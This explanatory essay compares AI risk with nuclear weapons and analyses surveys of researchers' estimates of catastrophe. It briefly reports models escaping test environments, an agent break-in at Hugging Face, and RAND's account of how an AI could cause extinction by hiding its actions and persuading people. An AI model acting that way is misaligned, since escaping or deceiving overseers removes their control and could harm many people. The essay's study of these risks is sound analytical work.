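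The most literal fear is that an AI system would launch nuclear weapons itself. A study from King's College London attracted attention in February 2026 because language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) calls such simulations misleading because no government is likely to give a machine the decision, above all because leaders do not like giving up their most important power. An enemy could also manipulate the data the system relies on, and nobody has records of past nuclear wars to train it on. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found no project that would use AI for nuclear decisions.

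These are good reasons to doubt that an AI system will be given the launch codes, but it wouldn't need them in Russell's scenario. He thinks that an AI system beyond human control could persuade people to start a nuclear war, for instance by hacking into early-warning systems. The people in charge would then have to judge, as Petrov did, whether an alarm was false, and this one would be more convincing. They might also have less time. The AI Frontiers commentary puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that new missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut it to less than ten. The author concludes that AI will not decide to start a nuclear war but is making humans more likely to start one.

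### Plutonium and copied software

To make a nuclear weapon, a state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can weigh and track. A stolen blueprint is useless without the material. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists of its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model and can make more copies.

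Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI and nuclear technology differ in excludability, meaning how far one party can keep others away from a resource. They see the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, a group of suppliers who decide which countries may have nuclear materials and for what. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that AI's spread is far harder to limit because dozens of firms in many countries develop it.

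Advanced computer chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC depends on, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. This is why Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with sufficient regulation at home could have powerful chips.

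Horowitz and Kahn think controls on chips can delay the spread of advanced AI but not prevent it. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China despite American restrictions. Chinese firms also have a strong incentive to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

A government that restricts chips might delay a rival who wants to train a more powerful model than any that exists. But it can do little about weights that a company has already published, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Chip controls are therefore better suited to a danger that arises only with the most advanced models, such as loss of control over a superintelligence, than to one that slightly older models can also pose, such as help with a biological weapon.

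Experts also disagree about how much AI would help people build weapons. Amodei has written that AI might become capable of producing biological weapons that threaten millions of people. Horowitz and Kahn take the possibility seriously but say it remains uncertain whether the risk is real or hypothetical. They add that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. The comparison is limited, because physicists take years to train and, unlike AI models, cannot be copied.

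AI systems are easy to copy, which is an argument against using nuclear controls for them but doesn't show that they are less dangerous than nuclear weapons. If Hinton is right about the danger, easy copying makes it worse.

### Inspections, rivals and Amodei's plan to slow down

Supporters of an international agreement on AI often point to nuclear arms control. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* article warns against crediting treaties alone. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under intense American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build nuclear weapons and did so. On this evidence, inspections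 help most when powerful states back them and the country being inspected can be persuaded not to build weapons.

The most detailed proposal by the head of an AI company is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it is increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He fears that, if unrestrained, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, he reads the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of what more capable agents with equally bad aims could do.

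His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could watch how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some would need legal help from governments to do so. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian ones they could verify.

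Amodei does not want training to stop. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The embedded evaluators are meant to solve the verification problem. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because they can count warheads and know roughly what each would do. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that an outsider can estimate the size of a rival's data centres but has no good way to tell how capable the models in them are or how they would perform in a war. Mistaken estimates were dangerous even when the weapons could be counted.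 In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Neither gap existed, but the belief in them contributed to the Cuban crisis.

Reactions to the essay show how hard the last part would be. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival companies expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back. Some critics saw the essay as marketing, and others thought slowing down was nowhere near enough.

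Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses game theory to explain why rivals might keep racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. Each does best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing while the other races, so racing is the better choice whatever the other does, although both would rather both slowed than both raced. In the game of chicken, the worst result is that both race, so a country that is sure the other will race does better to slow down.

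The prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken differ only in how bad it is for both sides to race, and experts disagree about how bad that would be with AI. A government that thinks AI is an ordinary technology will see a prisoner's dilemma and race. If it thinks instead that an uncontrolled race ends in extinction, it will see a game of chicken and have a reason to slow down even if its rival does not.

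Kluth adds that players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, since each can punish the other for cheating. He argues that this happened in the Cold War, when each side knew that an attack would bring retaliation. It may not hold for AI, because if one country can gain a permanent lead, as leaders fear, there may be no next round in which to punish cheating. Horowitz and Kahn think this fear is mostly mistaken for now. They argue that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI is more like engines or electricity, where a country's advantage grows gradually as its technology improves. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

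Others expect deterrence to keep working. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2025 that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, partly because nuclear weapons still discourage aggression. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, citing nuclear history, suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilizing. That history offers some support, since the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had them.

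But all of this is about states that threaten one another. Deterrence works on a government because it has cities and people to lose. An AI system that had escaped human control would have neither, so the Cold War doesn't show how to deter it.

### Demonstrated destruction and predicted destruction

Photographs and medical records from the ruined cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what nuclear weapons do, but no AI system has caused mass death. The *Foreign Affairs* article concludes that AI has not yet had its Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. Companies have admitted that their models escaped from test environments, but these incidents have done no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

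For some sceptics this is the main objection. Abbass calls percentages for human extinction "absolutely unscientific". Emily Bender, who had attacked the 2023 pause letter, says the companies' warnings fit a pattern of unfounded claims about their products' power. She accuses them of using catastrophe to distract people from harm they already cause. The companies do have an interest in seeming powerful, especially with share sales approaching, but that can't explain why Bengio and Hinton, who don't work for them, say much the same.

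Those who fear AI can answer that nuclear weapons were also once only a prediction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that recent work on uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". No one could demonstrate such a bomb until the first nuclear test six years later.

The precedent is a good one, but it also shows what the case about AI lacks. By 1939 physicists had measured how a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, so they could describe the mechanism and calculate whether it would work. Nobody can yet do that for loss of control of AI. The physicists also had groundless fears, such as that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could dismiss this one by calculation, but the worst predictions about AI cannot yet be tested that way.

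Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of computers under hostile control) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quotes this warning but adds that some experts find it far-fetched because the internet is so divided. The prediction is about what a swarm could do, so a year without such an attack would not fully refute it. The attack would be an economic catastrophe, but it would kill far fewer people than a nuclear war.

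Hinton thinks that waiting for proof is especially risky with AI, because if it takes over, "you don't get a second chance". His own forecast weakens this argument somewhat, since a recoverable "Chernobyl" would give people a warning if it came first. Russell suspects that governments may not act until a disaster of that size happens. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether smaller failures will come before a fatal one, as they often do with aircraft and reactors, because demanding evidence is reasonable only if they do.

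### RAND's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, which made its name with studies of nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could physically cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

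They looked at three routes.

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle to killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably could not cause extinction | Too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and too little soot |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausible, but very hard | Isolated communities that the diseases never reach |
| Changes to the climate | Ordinary warming could not, but much stronger greenhouse gases could | Making and releasing the gases without anyone noticing |

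The nuclear finding is based on a scenario in which an AI system somehow launches all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Even if it aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less material into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

The team calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.9999% to leave only 8,000. He thinks it is probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects. But an AI system would still have to infect the communities that cut themselves off when the disease appeared, or kill them by some other means.

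The least expected finding was that industrial gases could heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. People could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but industry can make gases that trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year.

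None of these disasters could happen by accident. Vermeer's team concluded that, to succeed, an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical equipment, persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough, and keep itself running once society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

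These findings partly support both sides. The sceptical hypothesis failed for two of the three routes, and the nuclear route was the least able to end humanity. If Vermeer is right, the most extreme disaster AI might cause would be worse than anything nuclear weapons could do, because it could leave no survivors, but it would also be far harder to bring about than a nuclear war, for which the weapons already exist.

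Russell argues that any list of routes may be incomplete, because people are no better able to say how a superintelligent AI might wipe them out than chimpanzees are to say how humans might. He mentions removing the oxygen from the atmosphere as an example of an attack nobody would prepare for. This objection has some force, but it cannot be tested, and it could be used to dismiss any physical limit as irrelevant. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, and it would still need factories, energy and time.

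A less speculative objection is that extinction is a very demanding standard. The largest war in the famine modelling leaves more than five billion people without food, yet it would not count as extinction under RAND's definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, has held a similar view for years. He thinks literal extinction is very unlikely because people are so numerous and widely spread, but he expects serious harm from unreliable systems and from people who misuse them. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

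### A general technology, not a bomb

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison most completely. They write that AI is "not a weapon at all". Nuclear power stations supply less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters in international politics mainly because of the bomb. AI has far wider uses, and even armed forces will mostly use it for tasks such as logistics and advice. Horowitz and Kahn think that treating AI as a weapon draws attention away from these uses and raises false hopes of stopping its spread. They would rather extend existing bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

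The other side wants something similar for now. Amodei proposes an agency like the one that certifies American aircraft, with the power to block a model that fails its tests. Russell wants licences like those for aviation and medicine. Unlike Horowitz and Kahn, they expect that such measures may soon be too weak.

AI's benefits matter to the argument because doing without AI would also harm people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he notes that his father died of an illness for which doctors found a cure a few years later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he also warned against "doomerism", by which he means any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks, as well as the belief that disaster is inevitable. Vermeer argues that people should not give up benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even if that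 catastrophe is extinction. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning laboratory, goes further and thinks that faster AI makes people safer. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, he named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real threats to large parts of humanity, and said that AI would help to solve them.

Curing disease is a strong reason to build medical AI, but a weaker reason to build a general superintelligence quickly, unless the cures depend on it. Hinton told *The Guardian* that AI could bring a wonderful future, but also that people might have been better off if they had never developed it.

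Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the sceptical view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, a tool that people can and should keep under control and that will change the world over decades. New methods appear quickly in laboratories, but companies have to turn them into useful products, and hospitals, banks and courts then have to reorganize their work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because people there demand proof that a system is safe. Society therefore has time, they argue, to notice problems and adapt.

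Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the usual remedy, which is to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands by restricting who has it, as with plutonium. They consider such restrictions hard to enforce and fragile, since safety then depends on a few companies never making a mistake. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences at the point of attack. For instance, an AI model asked to write a marketing email cannot detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can examine the message's links and origin. On this view, the best protection against AI-assisted attacks is often better protection against attacks in general. They regard loss of control as speculative and argue in the same essay that nobody has a sound basis for assigning it a probability.

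Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on slow adoption. Amodei's central claim in 2026 is that AI is speeding up its own development inside the companies, where no hospital or court has to approve it. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the system. Harm of that kind can occur before AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that good security could have stopped the agents, as it stops human hackers. Whether this remains true depends on whether defences improve as fast as the systems that attack them.

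## What did the survey that named nuclear war find?

The arguments of famous figures such as Hinton, LeCun and Amodei are weak evidence of how ordinary researchers see the danger. In May and June 2022, eleven researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University surveyed people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of this survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey. One of the survey's statements compared the severity of an AI catastrophe with that of all-out nuclear war.

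The answers are dated, since the survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, 30% of respondents who took a side expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half within ten years.

### Agreeing, disagreeing and guessing what colleagues think

Respondents saw 32 statements about disputes in the field, on subjects from the influence of private companies to the carbon footprint of large models. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The designers left out a neutral option so that people would pick a side, and told anyone with even a slight preference to choose a weak answer. People still unable to choose could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say.

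The published percentages combine "agree" with "weakly agree" and exclude everyone who opted out. Someone almost undecided therefore counts as much as someone certain, and Michael and colleagues warn that the totals probably include many people who do not hold the view strongly. Excluding those who opted out matters less, because they were fewer than 20% of respondents on every statement. This means that 36% of those who took a side is at least 29% of all respondents.

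After each group of statements, respondents also answered a "meta-question", guessing what share of their colleagues would agree by choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team took the idea from surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's accepted wisdom may rest on what people think their colleagues believe. People who misjudge their colleagues may waste effort defending a view that nobody disputes, or keep quiet about a worry that many share. The Center for AI Safety later hoped that its statement on extinction would ease the problem of people keeping quiet.

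The team wanted the views of active researchers, defined as people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. It counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, and the published results cover only them.

### A third agreed, as the field expected

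Respondents judged whether it was "plausible" that the "decisions" of AI systems could lead this century to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The table compares these results with some of the other answers.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
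| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
| Bigger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

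Respondents' average prediction of agreement with the catastrophe statement was only one percentage point too high, so as a group they knew how divided they were. But they overestimated almost threefold how many of their colleagues believed in scaling, the idea that existing methods need only more data and computing power, evidently because its supporters were so prominent in 2022.

The close match was partly luck, though. Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. The average predictions for all 32 statements fell between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Individuals were also much less accurate than the group. An earlier version of the paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), sorted respondents by their confidence in their predictions. The "completely confident" did worst, missing by 20.9 percentage points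 on average, and the "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5. Some of this error comes from the wide answer bands. The team treated a guess of 20–40% as 30%, so even someone who chose the right band for the catastrophe statement was counted as 6 points too low.

Twice as many respondents thought it plausible that AI could bring a new Industrial Revolution as thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe. Leaving aside opt-outs, at least 37% of respondents must have accepted that AI could transform society but rejected the idea that it could do as much harm as a nuclear war. A question only about how "consequential" AI would be could not have distinguished this group from their more worried colleagues.

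Agreement with the catastrophe statement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) than among other respondents. If every group opted out equally often, about 33% of those who were not women and 30% of those outside the minority group agreed. With only 81 women and 85 minority respondents, each group's figure has a margin of error of around 11 points. Michael and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but they speculate that people in these groups may doubt that society can manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately.

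Optimists worried too. Among those who expected NLP research to do good in future, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect it to do good. Altogether, 23% of respondents held both views, that the research would do good and that a catastrophe was plausible. (The question numbers beside this figure in the main text of the 2023 paper belong to two other statements, on NLP's past benefits and on the Industrial Revolution. They must be a misprint, because 89% and 73% agreed with those statements, so far more than 23% must have agreed with both. The paper's appendix has the right numbers.)

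Michael and colleagues suggest that the 23% may have thought a catastrophe plausible but unlikely, or may have thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh it. The first explanation seems more natural, since a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2% can call it plausible and still expect the work to turn out well.

### What respondents disliked about the question

The catastrophe statement drew many critical responses in the survey's comment boxes. Some respondents thought that "all-out nuclear war" set the bar far too high, and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. They are probably right, but those who disagreed for this reason still answered the question correctly, because the statement was about damage on the scale of a nuclear war and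 they didn't think AI could cause that much.

Other respondents objected to the word "decisions". In their view, AI systems do not decide anything, because people choose each system's training data, design, tests and uses. A researcher who held this view could fear an AI disaster as much as anyone and still reject the statement. The word also seems to exclude most misuse. If a terrorist released a pathogen they had designed with an AI model, the decision to kill would be the terrorist's, so someone who feared only that kind of attack could reasonably have disagreed with the statement.

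Respondents also imagined different events. Some called the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought a mistake by an AI system with only a minor role, such as supplying one warning signal among many, could be catastrophic if two countries were already close to war. But the statement covered any disaster as large as a nuclear war, including an engineered disease, so people who dismissed it because of the button had answered a narrower question. It was also unclear how large the disaster had to be, since estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war vary widely.

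The vaguest word was "plausible", which has no fixed probability. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some people may take it to mean merely possible and others likely. Two researchers could therefore give opposite answers even if both put the risk at one in a thousand, or the same answer even if their estimates differed a hundredfold. Surveys that ask for a probability avoid this problem but have others.

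The team had tried to find such faults in advance. Julian Michael, the first author, ran six pilot studies in early 2022 with about 26 people and rewrote statements that participants found leading or unclear. The team also considered giving some respondents a negated version of each statement but decided this would make the results too complicated to analyse. They still acknowledge that people answering quickly may replace a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI will make the world very strange quite soon. They also think some answers may have reflected which camp respondents identified with more than their conclusions about the risk. If so, the 36% partly measures how many researchers were willing to side with people who worry about AI catastrophe.

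### What if the people who did not answer think differently?

If the 327 respondents were a random sample of the 6,323 authors, the 36% would have a margin of sampling error of about 5 points, so the true figure would probably lie between 31% and 41%.

The respondents were not a random sample. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, in chat groups and at a conference in Dublin. It also wrote personally to 568 of the most prolific authors and promised to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey. Twitter was the most common way respondents heard of the survey (37%). About 95% of the target group never answered. If their views differed from those of the people who did, the result suffers from non-response bias, which the margin of error does not account for.

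To see how large this bias could be, let q be the share of non-respondents who would have agreed. Respondents make up 5.2% of the group and non-respondents 94.8%, so

true share = 0.052 × 36% + 0.948 × q.

| Share of non-respondents who would agree (q) | True share of the whole group |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 97% |

Counting people gives the same limits. If all 327 respondents had taken a side, 36% would be about 118 people. The true share of all 6,323 would then be 2% if none of the other 5,996 agreed (118 people) and 97% if they all did (6,114 people), so it depends almost entirely on people whose opinions nobody recorded.

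Neither limit is a serious estimate, because each requires thousands of researchers to hold the same view on a subject that split the respondents about one third to two thirds. The true share would be below 20% only if fewer than 19% of non-respondents agreed, and it would be a majority only if at least about 51% of them did. Neither is impossible, but concern about catastrophe would have to be much rarer or much more common among non-respondents than among respondents.

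One reason to doubt a difference of that size is that the survey was about NLP in general. Only one of its 32 statements concerned catastrophe, so few people would have taken part or stayed away because of that statement. Many of the 6,323 probably never saw the invitation, and others may have ignored it for ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not take part in a different survey when AI Impacts invited her. She explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers "asking me to do more work". But she also thought cases like hers could help skew that survey's results, and an expert on AI ethics may well view catastrophe differently from the average researcher.

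The sample's known imbalances would change the result much only if the groups held very different opinions. Among respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. If the Asian and Pacific respondents agreed 20 percentage points less often than everyone else, counting them as 26% of the total instead of 8% would lower the overall figure by 0.18 × 20, or 3.6 points, which is less than the margin of error.

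Michael and colleagues decided against corrections of this kind. They had no reliable figures on who the 6,323 authors were, and ACL members are only a rough substitute. Very few respondents came from some countries (only 3% lived in China), and those who answered an American survey may not resemble other researchers in their country. Three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow the field, and nobody knows how many of the 6,323 authors did.

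The meta-questions provide some further evidence because they were about the whole target group. Respondents work with people who never took the survey, and on average they expected 37% of the group to agree. If the true share had been 90%, that average would have been off by 53 points, far more than the 30 points by which their predictions about scaling missed the recorded answers. This evidence is weak, since people who heard of the survey through friends or Twitter may know mostly like-minded colleagues. Still, together with the survey's general subject, it makes a substantial minority much more believable than 2% or 97%, though it doesn't establish whether that minority was a quarter or nearly half.

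### How the 36% became a Stanford finding

The first reports appeared soon after the team posted its results online in August 2022. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, kept the word "plausible" and reported the complaint that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison. But the headline called specialists in language processing "AI researchers", and the article described a belief that AI could lead to "humanity's destruction", although the survey's statement didn't mention extinction.

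In April 2023 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reprinted the survey in the public opinion chapter of its annual review of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. Many journalists seem to have missed that Stanford had not carried out the survey itself. In its summary, *Public Opinion*, the institute attributed the answers to "a survey widely distributed to NLP researchers".

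*Fortune* covered the report on 10 April. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford" and once to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", which suggests that the respondents worked there. Futurism and The Jerusalem Post also attributed the survey to Stanford's institute. By 3 May, another *Fortune* article (Fortune, 2023) was calling it "a Stanford University survey published in April" and describing the respondents as AI and computer science researchers. It reported that 36% saw a danger in "entrusting advanced versions of A.I. with important decisions". The original statement did not mention advanced versions or entrusting anything to them.

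Several outlets quoted the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which came from the survey team's short title for the statement. Respondents never saw that title, which also omits the word "plausible". The phrase is also easy to misread. The Jerusalem Post, for example, discussed how AI might lead to "a nuclear catastrophe", though the survey mentioned nuclear war only to indicate how large a catastrophe it meant.

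Some reports were more careful. The Fox News article *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) correctly credited researchers from three universities and mentioned that more people disagreed than agreed. But it misquoted the statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible". Almost anything is possible, so this made the 64% who disagreed look more dismissive than they were. Futurism noted that the statement covered only harm from an AI system's own decisions, not from people who misuse AI.

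The largest change came in a press release by Atlas VPN, an internet privacy company, which IT-Online published. It described the 36% as "credible AI experts" who believe that AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century, but the 36% included respondents who only weakly agreed that AI could plausibly cause one. Even Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, gave the sample size for the 36% as 480 instead of 327, in a passage that Bausch (2023) quoted on a blog.

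No later poll of researchers seems to have included the same statement, so there is no direct way to tell whether agreement has risen since 2022. The closest survey is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, in which 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The two surveys measure different things, though their results look similar. The Institute defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, which is fewer than the WHO estimates COVID-19 caused and far below any estimate for an all-out nuclear war. It also asked for a probability, so the 40% excludes respondents who thought such a disaster plausible but put the chance below 5%.

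## What chance do AI researchers give to an outcome as bad as human extinction?

The NLP survey recorded whether researchers thought a catastrophe was plausible, but not how probable they thought it was. The best-known source of probabilities is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 under Katja Grace. It surveys researchers from across AI, and the worst outcomes it covers are as bad as human extinction, which is worse than the nuclear war in the NLP statement.

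### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The report's title describes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. These respondents know how to build AI systems, but most of them could qualify without having studied how such systems might affect society.

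AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, and these are the most quoted results. AI Impacts also asked two variants of this question. When the answers to all three are pooled, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

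The median answer to the same question doubled in about 14 months, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Concern probably grew somewhat, but it did not double. The median exaggerates the change because people like round numbers. Many respondents say 5% or 10% and few say 7%, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. In the pooled answers for 2024 it only just reached 10%, and it would have been lower if around 15 of the 1,489 respondents had said 5% instead.

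The answers also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, some as high as 100%. He is right that the median does not represent a consensus, but his conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is a little too strong, since about three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which would be an alarming chance of such an outcome.

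Nor is 10% the chance that everyone dies, because the question also counts permanent disempowerment and the survey does not separate the two.

Most respondents worried about things other than extinction when they considered the next thirty years. AI Impacts asked them how much concern each of several developments deserved. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme", as Portfolio reports it.

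| Development | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | about 70% |
| Authoritarian governments use AI to control their populations | about 70% |
| A powerful AI system has badly chosen goals | 46% |

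Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because researchers may think there is a small chance of extinction and still worry more about a lesser harm that is almost certain.

Respondents also disagreed about how to respond to the risk. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who chose a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

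### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

AI Impacts has asked an older question since 2016, so its results can be compared over a longer period. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five possibilities for its overall long-run effect on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

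Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to one as bad as human extinction. An analyst would call her an optimist because she gives 65% to good outcomes and 15% to bad ones, even though the 15% includes a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version October 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. According to VentureBeat, one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction.

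Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The researchers who expect AI to go well therefore overlap considerably with those who fear extinction.

These figures assume that HLMI exists, a condition easily lost when people repeat them. A researcher who sees a 60% chance that HLMI will ever be built, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is, puts the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. She might then add something for the harm that weaker systems could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, keeps the condition when it cites the 38%,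 but most headlines left it out. Scientific American noted that the stories of January 2024 all made some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

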